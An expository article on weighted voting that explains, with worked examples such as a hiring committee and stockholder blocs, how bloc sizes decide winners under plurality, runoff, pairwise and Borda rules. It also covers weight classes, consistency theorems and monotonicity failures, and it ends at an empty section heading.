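# Voting by weighted blocs: how bloc sizes decide the winner under plurality, pairwise and point-based rules

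## Voter blocs, weights and the rules that turn rankings into a winner

In weighted voting, some participants cast more votes than others. Shareholders vote in proportion to the shares they own, a disciplined party in a parliament casts as many votes as it has seats, and the directors on the Executive Board of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) cast votes that reflect their countries' financial contributions. When there are only two options, the one with more than half the votes wins. With three or more, there are several sensible ways to count, and they can produce different winners from the same votes.

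Social choice theory studies procedures that combine many people's preferences into one decision. It grew out of an eighteenth-century disagreement between two members of the French Academy of Sciences over how to turn rankings into a winner. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed giving each option points for its place in each voter's ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet proposed electing the option that beats every other option in a two-way vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* lists current advocates on both sides and treats the dispute as unsettled.

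A bloc is a group of voters, or a single voter with several votes, that casts all its votes for one ranking of the options. Its weight is the number or share of votes it holds, and shares add up to 1. The profile is the list of all blocs' rankings, without their weights. A voting rule takes a profile and a set of weights and returns a winner. Unless stated otherwise, two assumptions hold throughout. Blocs rank the options sincerely and without ties, and if two options tie in the result, the one earlier in the alphabet wins.

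The link between weights and ordinary voting is simple: a bloc of weight 6 counts as six identical ballots. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Weighted Committee Games*, turn this into a definition. They start from a rule r that treats all ballots alike, and write P1 for the ranking of bloc 1, w1 for its weight, and so on. The weighted rule is then

r|w(P1, P2, …, Pn) = r(P1 repeated w1 times, P2 repeated w2 times, …, Pn repeated wn times).

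Weighted voting is ordinary voting in which the members of each bloc all submit the same ranking, so it needs no special rules, and the properties of the ordinary rule carry over. The rules below are also homogeneous, meaning that copying the whole electorate any number of times does not change the result. Blocs of 6, 5 and 3 therefore produce the same result as blocs of 12, 10 and 6 with the same rankings, so it is enough to know each bloc's share of the voters.

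### Two options

Suppose three stockholders own 6, 5 and 2 million shares of a corporation and must choose between two proposals. The shares total 13 million, so a majority takes more than 6.5 million. None of the three has that many alone, but any two together do: 6 + 5 = 11, 6 + 2 = 8 and 5 + 2 = 7. The proposal that two of them prefer therefore wins, just as it would if each stockholder had one vote.

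The same holds for a split of 48%, 24% and 28%, and even for weights of 49, 49 and 1. The exact weights make no difference as long as all three blocs have some weight and none has half or more. A bloc with more than half is a dictator, meaning its first choice wins whatever the others rank. In the remaining cases, a bloc has exactly half. With weights of 2, 1 and 1, bloc 1 wins if either of the others joins it, and if both oppose it, the tie-breaking convention settles the 2–2 tie. *Weighted Scoring Committees* (Mayer and Napel, 2021) lists four distinct cases for three blocs and two options, whose simplest examples are (1,0,0), (1,1,0), (1,1,1) and (2,1,1).

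This depends on the quota, the share of votes that a rule requires for a decision. If the company's charter requires two thirds of the votes to change the status quo, the threshold becomes 8.67 million shares. The two largest holders can still reach it together, with 11 million, but the other two pairs have only 8 million and 7 million. The smallest holder can no longer affect the outcome, and each of the other two has a veto. If the three holdings were equal, any two holders could pass a change, because they would have exactly two thirds of the votes.

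All the common voting rules pick the same winner when there are only two options and the quota is one half, but they can disagree when there are three or more. With two options, a bloc that puts one first puts the other last, so a rule compares the same two sums of bloc weights whether it counts first places, last places or points.

### The rules for three or more options

Under the plurality rule, each bloc's weight goes to the option it ranks first, and the option with the most weight wins. Lower rankings do not count. Since the winner may have far less than half of the votes, many elections, including the French presidential election, add a second round. Under plurality with a runoff, an option with more than half of the first-place votes wins immediately. Otherwise, the top two options meet in a second vote, in which each bloc supports whichever it ranks higher.

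Other rules break the decision into two-way contests. Option X beats option Y by pairwise majority if the blocs that rank X above Y hold more than half the weight. An option that beats every other this way is the Condorcet winner, but there may not be one. If three equal blocs rank *a*>*b*>*c*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *c*>*a*>*b*, then *a* beats *b*, *b* beats *c* and *c* beats *a*, each by two blocs to one, which is called a majority cycle. The Copeland rule chooses the option with the most pairwise wins, so it elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. It can also choose a winner when there is none, but in a cycle like this one it has to break a three-way tie.

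A scoring rule gives fixed points for each rank, multiplies them by each bloc's weight, and elects the option with the highest total. The Borda rule gives an option one point for each option ranked below it, so the points are 2, 1 and 0 with three options and 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 with five. Plurality and antiplurality are also scoring rules. Plurality gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Antiplurality gives one point for every place except the last, so the option ranked last by the least weight wins. Only the relative spacing between the points matters. Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2021) point out in *The Art and Beauty of Voting Power* that points of (2, 1, 0), (1, ½, 0) and (4, 3, 2) always elect the same option.

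In one example of scoring rules, a sports club has four blocs with 5, 4, 3 and 1 votes and must choose between Ann, Bob and Clara. The blocs of 5 and 1 rank Bob first, Clara second and Ann last. The bloc of 4 ranks Ann, Clara, Bob, and the bloc of 3 ranks Ann, Bob, Clara. Ann wins under plurality with 7 votes to Bob's 6. Bob wins under Borda with 15 points to Ann's 14 and Clara's 10. Clara, whom nobody puts first, wins under antiplurality because only 3 votes place her last, against 4 for Bob and 6 for Ann. Ann is also the Condorcet winner, since 7 of the 13 votes put her first. Borda and antiplurality can therefore reject an option that a majority ranks first.

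### A hiring committee with four rules and four winners

In a second example, the runoff and pairwise voting also give different results from plurality. *Influence in Weighted Committees* (Kurz, Mayer and Napel, 2019) describes a hiring committee of 14, made up of blocs of 6, 5 and 3 members, that must fill one post from five candidates.

| | Bloc 1 (6 members) | Bloc 2 (5 members) | Bloc 3 (3 members) |
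|---|---|---|---|
| Best | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Second | *d* | *c* | *e* |
| Third | *e* | *d* | *d* |
| Fourth | *c* | *e* | *b* |
| Worst | *b* | *a* | *a* |

Under plurality, *a* wins with 6 votes against 5 for *b* and 3 for *c*.

Candidate *a*'s six votes are less than half of 14, so under a runoff rule *a* and *b* go to a second round. Bloc 3's candidate has been eliminated, and the bloc ranks *b* above *a*, so its three votes go to *b*, who wins 8 to 6.

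Candidate *c* beats every other candidate in a two-way vote. Blocs 2 and 3 prefer *c* to *a*, *d* and *e*, so *c* beats each of them 8 to 6. Blocs 1 and 3 prefer *c* to *b*, so *c* beats *b* 9 to 5. Therefore *c* is the Condorcet winner, and the Copeland rule elects *c*.

The Borda totals look like this:

| Candidate | Bloc 1 | Bloc 2 | Bloc 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 6·4 = 24 | 0 | 0 | 24 |
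| *b* | 0 | 5·4 = 20 | 3·1 = 3 | 23 |
| *c* | 6·1 = 6 | 5·3 = 15 | 3·4 = 12 | 33 |
| *d* | 6·3 = 18 | 5·2 = 10 | 3·2 = 6 | 34 |
| *e* | 6·2 = 12 | 5·1 = 5 | 3·3 = 9 | 26 |

Candidate *d* wins by 34 points to 33, although no bloc has *d* as its favourite and *d* loses the direct vote against *c*. An option's Borda score equals the total votes it receives in all its two-way contests. Candidate *c* gets 8, 9, 8 and 8 votes. Candidate *d* gets 8 against *a*, 9 against *b*, 6 against *c* and 11 against *e*, since blocs 1 and 2 both prefer *d* to *e*. The large win over *e*, who has no chance of getting the job, makes up for the defeat by *c*. Condorcet's approach counts the contests an option wins, while Borda's counts the votes it receives in all its contests, so the two can choose different winners when some victories are much larger than others.

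Even *e* can win under approval voting, in which each voter approves any number of candidates. A ranking does not determine how many candidates a voter approves. If bloc 1 approves *a*, *d* and *e*, bloc 2 approves only *b*, and bloc 3 approves *c* and *e*, then *e* wins with 9 approvals. Under antiplurality, *c*, *d* and *e* tie because no voter ranks any of them last.

Kurz and colleagues start by observing that, with hindsight, bloc 1 should have argued for plurality, bloc 2 for a runoff and bloc 3 for pairwise votes. Each bloc could have got the winner it wanted without a majority if it had been able to choose the rule.

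### Every comparison is a weighted sum

The same calculation gives each of these results and the exact weights at which it changes. For any two options, a bloc's coefficient is the amount that one of its votes adds to the first option's lead over the second. The first option's total lead is the sum of each bloc's coefficient times its weight, and the two options swap order where this sum crosses zero.

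The rules differ in the coefficients. In a pairwise vote of X against Y, a bloc's coefficient is +1 if it ranks X higher and −1 if it ranks Y higher. Under plurality it is +1 if the bloc puts X first, −1 if it puts Y first, and 0 if it puts something else first. Under Borda it is the number of places by which X stands above Y, with a minus sign if X stands below. For the hiring committee the sums that matter are these:

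| Rule | Lead | Weighted sum | Value at 6, 5, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | *a* over *b* | w1 − w2 | 1 |
| Plurality | *a* over *c* | w1 − w3 | 3 |
| Pairwise majority | *c* over *a*, *d* and *e* | w2 + w3 − w1 | 2 |
| Pairwise majority | *c* over *b* | w1 + w3 − w2 | 4 |
| Borda | *d* over *c* | 2·w1 − w2 − 2·w3 | 1 |
| Borda | *d* over *e* | w1 + w2 − w3 | 8 |
| Borda | *d* over *a* | 2·w2 + 2·w3 − w1 | 10 |
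| Borda | *d* over *b* | 3·w1 − 2·w2 + w3 | 11 |

A rule's winner stays the same as long as every sum the rule uses to compare the winner with a rival stays positive. Candidate *a* wins under plurality while w1 exceeds both w2 and w3. Candidate *c* is the Condorcet winner while w2 + w3 exceeds w1 and w1 + w3 exceeds w2, that is, while blocs 1 and 2 each have less than half of the votes. Bloc 3 can be any size that meets these conditions.

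Under the Borda rule, each member of bloc 1 gives *d* three points and *c* one, which adds 2 to *d*'s lead over *c*. Each member of bloc 2 gives *d* two points and *c* three, which reduces the lead by 1, and each member of bloc 3 gives *d* two and *c* four, which reduces it by 2. So *d* stays ahead of *c* only while 2·w1 > w2 + 2·w3. With the current weights, this is 12 > 11. If one member of bloc 1 leaves the committee, the left side falls to 10 and *c* wins by 32 points to 31. The departure also creates a 5–5 plurality tie between *a* and *b*. However, *b* still wins the runoff, now beating *a* by 8 to 5, and *c* is still the Condorcet winner, now beating each of the other four by 8 to 5.

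A threshold is a value of the weights at which the winner changes, and the margin of victory is the smallest change in votes or weight that changes the winner. A sum can be zero without the winner changing there. If two members of bloc 2 move to bloc 3, the blocs have 6, 3 and 5 members. Candidate *c* now has more first places than *b*, but *a* still wins under plurality because *b* and *c* were competing for second place. Under the runoff, the same move changes the winner from *b* to *c*, who now faces *a* in the second round and wins by 8 to 6. For these rankings, *b* wins the runoff only if bloc 2 has more than half of the votes, or if bloc 3 is the smallest and bloc 1 has less than half.

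The coefficients also show why Borda and Condorcet disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an electorate of 21 in which 3 voters rank *A*>*B*>*C*>*D*, 5 rank *A*>*C*>*B*>*D*, 7 rank *B*>*D*>*C*>*A* and 6 rank *C*>*B*>*D*>*A*. *A* wins under plurality with 8 first places, although 13 voters rank *A* last. In the direct vote *C* beats *B* by 5 + 6 − 3 − 7 = 1. Under Borda the lead of *B* over *C* is 3 − 5 + 2·7 − 6 = 6, and *B* wins by 44 points to 38. The only change is that Borda gives double weight to the seven voters who place *D* between *B* and *C*. All 21 voters prefer *B* to *D*, so *D* is hardly a serious contender, but its position affects how far apart Borda places *B* and *C*. Supporters of Borda can say that these seven voters have shown a wider gap between *B* and *C* than the others have, while supporters of Condorcet can answer that the gap depends on which other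 options were on the ballot.

### The triangle of weight shares

Each possible division of the votes among three blocs can be shown as a point in an equilateral triangle whose corners are numbered to match the blocs. A bloc's share rises evenly from zero on the side opposite its corner to all the votes at the corner. The three blocs are equal at the centre, and at the midpoint of a side two blocs have half the votes each and the third has none. The hiring committee, with shares of about 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, lies close to the centre, shifted towards corner 1 and away from corner 3.

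Each weighted sum is zero along a straight line, and these lines cut the triangle into regions with different winners. For the committee's rankings under plurality, the borders run from the centre to the midpoint of each side. They form three kite-shaped regions of equal size, with *a* winning around corner 1, *b* around corner 2 and *c* around corner 3. The committee's weights lie in the region of *a*, close to the border with *b*.

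Under pairwise majority, two lines divide the triangle. One joins the midpoints of the two sides that meet at corner 1 and marks the distributions in which bloc 1 has exactly half the weight. The other does the same for bloc 2 at corner 2. Between the first line and corner 1, *a* wins because bloc 1 is a dictator and *a* is its favourite. Between the second line and corner 2, *b* wins for the same reason. *c* wins everywhere else, including the whole middle of the triangle, and the committee is well inside that region.

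The Borda rule divides the triangle into four regions, one for each candidate. Candidate *a* wins only where bloc 1 has more than two thirds of the votes. Candidate *b* wins around corner 2, and *c* wins in a large region around corner 3. Candidate *d* wins in the space between them but at no corner, because no bloc ranks *d* first. The border between *d* and *c* runs from the point where blocs 1, 2 and 3 have shares of 5/14, 8/14 and 1/14, which gives *b*, *c* and *d* equal scores, to the point where blocs 1 and 3 have half each. If bloc 3 keeps its share of 0.21, the border lies where bloc 1 has 0.405, compared with its actual share of 0.429.

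Candidate *e* has no region, because no bloc weights can make it the Borda winner with these rankings. To beat *c*, *e* needs w1 > 2·w2 + w3, and to beat *d* it needs w3 > w1 + w2. The first condition requires bloc 1 to be larger than bloc 3, and the second requires bloc 3 to be larger than bloc 1.

### Why scoring rules have convex winning regions

A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Under a scoring rule, every option's winning region is convex, for any profile and any number of blocs. Suppose *d* has more points than *c* at two different distributions of weight. *d*'s lead over *c* is a weighted sum, so at any average of the two distributions it equals the same average of the two leads, which is positive because both leads are. The same holds for *d* against every other option, so if *d* wins at both distributions, it wins everywhere on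 the line between them.

Convexity also means that if two committees would separately choose the same option, they will choose it when merged, because the merged committee's shares are an average of the two committees' shares, weighted by size. Social choice theorists call this property consistency. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, trace it to three independent sources in 1973 and 1974, including the mathematician H. P. Young. Janson (2016), in *Phragmén's and Thiele's Election Methods*, states that a method is consistent exactly when the set of vote counts that leads to each outcome is convex.

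Young proved the converse in 1975. Among rules that treat all voters alike and all options alike, and that let a large enough group override a small one, only scoring rules are consistent. (Without the condition on large groups, a consistent rule could also use a second scoring rule to break ties in the first.) The geometry makes this plausible. A flat boundary can always separate two convex regions that do not overlap, and it consists of the points where some weighted sum equals zero. If the rule treats all options alike, each coefficient in that sum can depend only on the places the two options hold in a ranking, and it turns out to be the difference between the fixed scores for those places.

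The runoff and the Copeland rule must therefore fail somewhere, and the hiring committee provides an example for the runoff. Under that rule, the committee elects *b*. A second committee of nine, with five members who rank the candidates as bloc 2 does and four who rank them as bloc 3 does, also elects *b*, outright, with five of the nine votes. If the two committees merge, the blocs have 6, 10 and 7 members. Now *a* has the fewest first places and drops out, bloc 1 prefers *c* to *b*, and *c* wins the second round by 13 to 10. On the straight line between the two committees in the triangle, the runoff winner is *b*, then *c*, then *b* again.

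Young and Levenglick (1977), in *A Consistent Extension of Condorcet's Election Principle*, proved that with three or more options no rule that always elects the Condorcet winner is consistent. An example with nine voters shows why. Three of them form a majority cycle, ranking *a*>*b*>*c*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *c*>*a*>*b*. Suppose the rule chooses *a*. The options are in symmetric positions, so the same argument works for *b* or *c* with the names swapped. A second group of three has the same rankings, so the rule chooses *a* there too. In the third group two voters rank *a*>*c*>*b* and one ranks *c*>*a*>*b*, so *a* is the Condorcet winner. Since *a* wins in all three groups, a consistent rule must also elect *a* when the nine vote together. But among the nine, *c* beats both *a* and *b* by 5 to 4, so *c* is the Condorcet winner. Brandl and Brandt report that nine is the smallest number of voters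 for which this conflict arises with three options.

The conflict comes entirely from cycles, where a rule has to choose a winner for weights that produce no Condorcet winner. For a fixed profile, the weights that make a given option the Condorcet winner form a convex region, because each of its pairwise wins requires a weighted sum to be above zero. The hiring committee has no cycle at any weights, so the three pairwise regions in its triangle are all convex.

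Two ways around the theorem change what counts as a result. Young and Levenglick require consistency of whole rankings, meaning that if two committees arrive at the same complete order of the options, so must their union. One method, Kemeny's rule, satisfies this and respects Condorcet winners. It picks the order with the least total disagreement with the voters' rankings. Brandl and Brandt allow lotteries over the options. A method called maximal lotteries is consistent and gives a Condorcet winner all the probability. In the nine-voter example, it gives each option one third in the two cyclic groups and gives *a* all the probability in the third, so the groups no longer agree on a result and consistency does not apply. Neither method solves the problem for a rule that must name a single winner in every case.

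Convexity helps when the weights are known only roughly. If an analyst knows the rankings and can place the true shares within a triangle or other polygon of possible values, then under a scoring rule the analyst only has to compute the winner at the corners. An option that wins at every corner also wins everywhere inside. Under a runoff, it may not.

### Thresholds for one profile, weight classes for all profiles

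So far the rankings have stayed fixed while the weights changed. That suits a committee that knows its members' views and wonders whether one more vote would have mattered. A shareholder thinking of buying more stock needs a different approach, because the stock will count in many future decisions with rankings that nobody yet knows. The relevant concept is the weight class, a set of weight distributions that produce the same winner for every possible profile under a given rule, up to relabelling of blocs. For example, the weights (3,2,2) and (2,3,2) belong to the same class because they differ only in the names of the blocs.

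With two options, stockholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares are equivalent to three equal ones, but with three options under the plurality rule they are not. If all three favour different candidates, the largest holder's candidate wins by 6 to 5 to 2, whereas equal holders would tie. A split of 48%, 24% and 28% is still equivalent to 6, 5 and 2 under plurality, because in both cases the largest holder's candidate wins unless the other two agree on another one.

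Two weight distributions belong to different Borda classes if they produce different winners for some set of rankings, even if they produce the same winner for another. Suppose bloc 1 of the hiring committee gains a member, changing the weights from 6, 5 and 3 to 7, 5 and 3. With the original rankings, *d* still wins under Borda, now by 37 points to 34. But suppose the committee next has a shortlist of three, and bloc 1 ranks *a*>*c*>*b*, bloc 2 ranks *b*>*c*>*a* and bloc 3 ranks *b*>*a*>*c*. With the old weights *b* wins by 16 points to 15, but with the new weights *a* wins by 17 to 16.

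One finds a class by writing down, for each profile, the inequalities the weights must satisfy to keep the same winner. Kurz and colleagues do this for the Borda rule with three options and three blocs of weights 5, 2 and 1. Each bloc can rank the options in 6 ways, which gives 6³ = 216 profiles. The inequalities from four of these profiles are enough to determine the class.

- If the blocs rank *c*>*a*>*b*, *b*>*a*>*c* and *a*>*b*>*c*, then *c* wins with 10 points to 9 for *a*. To preserve this, w1 must be greater than w2 + 2·w3.
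- If they rank *c*>*a*>*b*, *a*>*b*>*c* and *b*>*a*>*c*, then *a* and *c* tie at 10 and *a* wins on the alphabet. That requires w1 to be at most 2·w2 + w3.
- If they rank *a*>*b*>*c*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *b*>*a*>*c*, then *a* and *b* tie at 11 and *a* wins again. That requires w1 to be at least 2·w2 + w3.
- If they rank *a*>*b*>*c*, *b*>*c*>*a* and *b*>*c*>*a*, then *b* wins by 11 to 10, so w1 must be less than 2·w2 + 2·w3.

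The two middle conditions together require w1 = 2·w2 + w3. Given this, the first condition reduces to w2 > w3 and the last to w3 > 0. The other 212 profiles add no further conditions. Weights of (7,3,1) and (8,3,2) are in the class, and (6,2,1) is not. In the triangle the class is a line segment, so even a tiny change in bloc 1's weight alone gives weights outside the class. Under plurality or pairwise majority, the same weights of 5, 2 and 1 make bloc 1 a dictator, and it remains one even if its weight changes a good deal.

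This difference comes from the coefficients. The borders between weight classes are the thresholds of all profiles taken together, so the difference depends on how many distinct lines the coefficients allow. In pairwise votes every coefficient is +1 or −1, so with three blocs a sum can be zero only when one bloc weighs as much as the other two together. This gives three lines. Plurality also allows coefficients of 0, which adds the three lines on which two blocs have equal weight. Borda with three options allows coefficients of ±1 and ±2, which give 21 lines. Each further option allows a larger Borda coefficient and therefore more lines. Under Copeland, further options add no lines because its comparisons are still pairwise votes.

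Small changes in weight are therefore most likely to matter for some decision under Borda, so it has 51 classes for three blocs and three options, compared with 6 for plurality. A particular Borda election need not be close, however. The hiring committee's score was 34 to 33, but *d* would still have won the job by a wide margin if bloc 1 had had eight members.

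## Plurality voting and the two-round runoff

The plurality rule counts only first places, so three blocs can produce only three cases. All three may have the same favourite, two may agree against the third, or all three may differ. Below, w1 is the weight of the largest bloc and w3 is the weight of the smallest.

If w1 is greater than w2 + w3, bloc 1 is a dictator. If every bloc has less than half the weight, an option wins whenever two blocs rank it first. The sizes then matter only when all three blocs have different favourites, in which case bloc 1's favourite wins.

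Suppose the stockholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares must choose one of three candidates for chief executive. Each has three possible favourites, which makes 27 combinations. Holder 1's candidate loses only in the 6 combinations where holders 2 and 3 agree on someone else.

Shares of 48%, 24% and 28% leave the winner unchanged in each of the 27 combinations. Making holder 3 larger than holder 2 has no effect because neither can win alone. Equal shares produce a tie in the 6 combinations where all three favourites differ, and in 4 of these the alphabetical tie-break gives the win to someone other than holder 1's favourite.

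If the other two keep their 5 and 2 million shares, holder 1's thresholds are 5 and 7 million. Buying another half a million shares would not change any decision about the chief executive, but holding more than 7 million would give holder 1 complete control.

### The six weight classes for three blocs

With three blocs and three or more options, plurality voting always has six weight classes. Kurz and colleagues represent each class by its smallest whole-number weights.

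| Smallest weights | Condition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0) | w1 > w2 + w3 | Bloc 1 is a dictator |
| (1,1,0) | w1 = w2 and w3 = 0 | Blocs 1 and 2 tie whenever they disagree |
| (2,1,1) | w1 = w2 + w3 and w3 > 0 | Bloc 1 wins unless the other two agree on another option, which produces a tie |
| (1,1,1) | w1 = w2 = w3 | Any two blocs win together; if all differ, three options tie |
| (2,2,1) | w1 = w2 > w3 > 0 | Any two blocs win together; if all differ, the favourites of blocs 1 and 2 tie |
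| (3,2,2) | w2 + w3 > w1 > w2 ≥ w3 | Any two blocs win together; if all differ, bloc 1 wins |

With two options, the classes (1,1,1), (2,2,1) and (3,2,2) are a single class, because at least two of the three blocs must share a favourite, and any two blocs outvote the third. A third option splits this class according to how many blocs tie for largest. Stockholders with 6, 5 and 2 million shares belong to (3,2,2), as do those with 48%, 28% and 24%.

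Four of the six conditions contain an equality between weights, so a small change in the weights can break them. In the triangle of weight shares, the classes they define are only lines or points. The dictator class, (1,0,0), covers the three corner regions, which make up three quarters of the triangle's area, and (3,2,2) covers the middle quarter. A committee in either class can usually gain or lose a few votes without changing its decisions.

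Game theorists had studied weighted plurality before Kurz and colleagues counted its classes. E. M. Bolger extended a standard measure of voting power to presidential elections with several candidates in 1983, and in 1986 he introduced multicandidate voting games, in which each player votes for one candidate. Chua, Ueng and Huang studied these as weighted plurality games in 2002 and identified the games without ties for three and four players. For three players, those are the classes (1,0,0) and (3,2,2). Bolger and his successors mainly wanted to measure power. Kurz and colleagues point out that the number of classes limits the number of possible power distributions, which is at most 36 for four players.

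### More blocs and more options

Four blocs have 34 classes when there are three options and 36 when there are four or more. Five blocs have 852 classes with three options, compared with 27 with two. Kurz and colleagues stopped their computer search for six blocs and three options after it had found more than 147,000 classes. The number grows so fast because there are many more ways for several blocs to combine behind one option, and each comparison between two combinations is a possible threshold.

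The two extra classes for four blocs come from the case in which all four have different favourites, which requires four options. Committees with weights (2,2,2,1), (4,4,3,2) and (5,4,4,2) illustrate this. With three options, at least two of the four blocs must share a favourite. In all three committees, any two blocs together outweigh either of the others alone, and if the blocs divide two against two, the side without the smallest bloc wins. The three committees therefore always make the same decision when there are three options. With four options and four different favourites, the first committee has a three-way tie, the second has a two-way tie, and in the third the largest bloc wins.

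With four blocs, a fifth option creates no new classes of weights, because at most four options can receive first places. Kurz and colleagues prove this for any number of blocs n. Suppose two sets of weights produce different winners for some profile with more than n options. Removing options that no bloc ranks first, until n are left, does not change the first-place weight of any remaining option, so the winners still differ. They also still differ if options are added at the bottom of every ranking, because this does not change any plurality score. The classes are therefore the same for every number of options from n upwards.

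### Vote splitting

Vote splitting occurs when blocs that together could defeat an option support different rivals, letting it win. Suppose the stockholders are choosing between Ann and Bob. Holder 1 wants Ann, and holders 2 and 3 want Bob, who wins by 7 million votes to 6 million. If Clara then enters, and holder 3 prefers her to Bob and Bob to Ann, Ann wins with 6 million votes to Bob's 5 million and Clara's 2 million, although no holder's preference between Ann and Bob has changed.

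If holder 2 ranks the candidates Bob, Clara, Ann, the two smaller holders have a reason to unite. Together they could elect either Bob or Clara over Ann by 7 million votes to 6 million, and both would get their first or second choice instead of their last. But holder 2 wants to unite behind Bob and holder 3 behind Clara, and the plurality rule does not settle which of them should give way. Holder 2 has more than twice as many shares as holder 3, but their total is 7 million whichever candidate they choose.

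Splitting the vote does not always defeat a majority's preference. If holders 2 and 3 both rank Ann second, Ann would beat Bob by 8 to 5 and Clara by 11 to 2. Uniting behind Bob or Clara would then help one of these holders and hurt the other. Splitting can change the result only if at least one of them prefers the other's favourite to Ann.

The weight that the largest bloc needs to win falls as its opponents divide among more options. Suppose a bloc holds a share s of the weight and the remaining 1 − s divides equally among k other options. The bloc wins if s > (1 − s)/k, which simplifies to s > 1/(k + 1). It needs more than half against one rival option, more than a third against two, and more than a fifth against four.

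Chance alone has a similar effect with three blocs. Suppose each has less than half the weight and the blocs choose their favourites independently and at random from m options. The largest bloc then loses only if the other two share a favourite that differs from its own. The probability of this is (m − 1)/m², which is 22% with three options, 16% with five and 9% with ten. Kurz and colleagues find that the largest bloc's influence therefore approaches that of a dictator as the number of options grows.

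### Reaching the final and winning it

A second round lets divided blocs unite after the first vote. According to *Approval with Runoff* (2022), plurality with a runoff is the most common rule for presidential elections worldwide. France chose it so that its president would have a majority, not just a plurality, as the editor of Slate France explains in FairVote's *It really makes the principle one people one vote true*. FairVote is a US group that campaigns for a related system, instant runoff, in which voters rank the candidates once. Officials eliminate the candidate with the fewest first places, transfer those votes to each voter's next choice, and repeat until someone has a majority. With three candidates, the two systems elect the same winner if voters do not change their minds between rounds.

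If no option has a majority of first places, the winner of a runoff must be among the top two in first places, and blocs with more than half the total weight must rank it above the other finalist. An option can therefore reach the final with a small share of first places, but it cannot win if a majority prefers the other finalist.

When three blocs each have less than half the weight and different favourites, the largest bloc's favourite wins under plurality. Under a runoff, the favourites of the two larger blocs go to the final, and the smallest bloc chooses between them. In the earlier example with Ann, Bob and Clara, holder 2's favourite, Bob, reaches the final with that holder's 5 million votes and beats Ann with holder 3's support. This fits the finding of Kurz and colleagues that small and medium blocs generally have more influence under a runoff than under plurality.

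With the same rankings, the winner changes at different bloc sizes under the two rules. Suppose holder 1 ranks Ann, Bob, Clara, holder 2 ranks Bob, Clara, Ann, and holder 3 ranks Clara, Bob, Ann. The first two holdings stay at 6 and 5 million, while holder 3's grows from zero. Under plurality, Ann wins until holder 3 passes 6 million, and then Clara wins. Under a runoff, Ann wins only until holder 3 passes 1 million, because holder 1 has a majority until then. Bob then wins until holder 3 passes 5 million, when Clara replaces him in the final and beats Ann with holder 2's votes.

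Vote splitting can still affect the first round of a runoff system. In the first round of the 2002 French presidential election, Jacques Chirac received 19.88% of the vote, Jean-Marie Le Pen of the far-right National Front 16.86% and the Socialist Lionel Jospin 16.18%. Jospin missed the second round by 0.68 percentage points, which the blog On Elections (2017) attributes to the division of the left-wing vote. The Green, Communist and Radical Left candidates received another 10.94% between them, and Jospin would have finished ahead of Le Pen if three in ten of the Radical Left candidate's voters had chosen him instead. Chirac won the second round with 82.21%.

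Instant runoff handles this problem better because it removes candidates one at a time. Votes for a minor left-wing candidate could have moved to Jospin before the field narrowed to two, provided those voters ranked him next. FairVote's *Single-winner Voting Method Comparison Chart* rates resistance to such "spoiler" candidates as low for plurality, medium for a two-round runoff and high for instant runoff. FairVote supports instant runoff, but research on real ballots is consistent with that high rating. The Institute for Mathematics and Democracy's *Empirical analysis of ranked choice voting methods* examined about 4,000 elections, including some 2,000 political ones from the United States, Australia and Scotland, and found that instant runoff and methods that elect the Condorcet winner were the least likely to suffer from spoilers.

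### Losing by gaining votes

Both kinds of runoff have the defect that they are not monotonic. A voting rule is monotonic if a winning option never loses because some voters move it higher in their rankings and change nothing else. Plurality is monotonic because such a change cannot lower the winner's score or raise a rival's. An example with 17 votes shows that runoffs can violate this condition.

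| Weight | Original ranking | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | *A*>*B*>*C* | *A*>*B*>*C* |
| 5 | *C*>*A*>*B* | *C*>*A*>*B* |
| 4 | *B*>*C*>*A* | *B*>*C*>*A* |
| 2 | *B*>*A*>*C* | *A*>*B*>*C* |

At first *A* and *B* have 6 first places each and *C* has 5. *C* drops out, the bloc of 5 prefers *A* to *B*, and *A* wins the final by 11 to 6. Then the bloc of 2 comes to prefer *A* to *B*. Now *A* has 8 first places, *C* has 5 and *B* has 4, so *B* drops out. The bloc of 4 prefers *C* to *A*, and *C* wins by 9 to 8. By moving the original winner up to first place, the bloc of 2 has caused its last choice to win.

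*C* would have beaten *A* by 9 to 8 before the switch too, because the bloc of 2 always preferred *A* to *C*. *A* won the original election with 6 first places because it faced *B* in the final. The switch gave *A* 8 first places but took votes from *B*, so *A* faced *C* instead and lost. If one member of the bloc of 4 also moved *A* to the top, *A* would have 9 of the 17 first places and win outright.

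Keskin, Sanver and Tosunlu (2022), in *Monotonicity violations under plurality with a runoff*, give an exact condition for this change of finalist. Suppose the leading option has a share p1 of the first places and goes on to win the runoff, and the next two options have p2 and p3. A transfer of x from the second option to the first brings the third into the final if x is greater than p2 − p3. The leader still has to face a final if p1 + x stays below one half. There is such an x exactly when

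½ − p1 > p2 − p3.

In the example, these differences are 2.5 votes and 1 vote, so 2 votes is the only whole-number transfer that meets the condition. This condition is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of failure, because the new finalist must also beat the old winner.

With only three options, p1 + p2 = 1 − p3. The condition then becomes 1 − 2·p3 < ½, so p3 must be greater than one quarter. The opposite failure, in which a losing option would have won with fewer votes, requires the third-placed option to have more than one sixth. The loser must lead in the first round, with p1 − p2 greater than p2 − p3, so that it can give up enough votes to change its opponent and still reach the final. This means p2 is less than one third. Since p1 is below one half, p2 + p3 is above one half, so p3 must be above one sixth.

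The example needs four blocs. With three blocs that each have less than half the weight, a whole bloc cannot cause the failure by raising the winner. The winner has one bloc's first places, so a second bloc that puts it first gives it a majority. If the second bloc raises it without putting it first, the finalists stay the same and the winner can only do better in the final. The failure can still occur with three blocs if individual members move from one bloc to another. Keskin and colleagues use blocs of 42, 27 and 24 with the rankings *A*>*B*>*C*, *B*>*C*>*A* and *C*>*A*>*B*. *A* wins, but if four members of the second bloc join the first, *C* reaches the final and beats *A* by 47 to 46. If five join, *A* has a majority and wins.

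### How often the failure occurs

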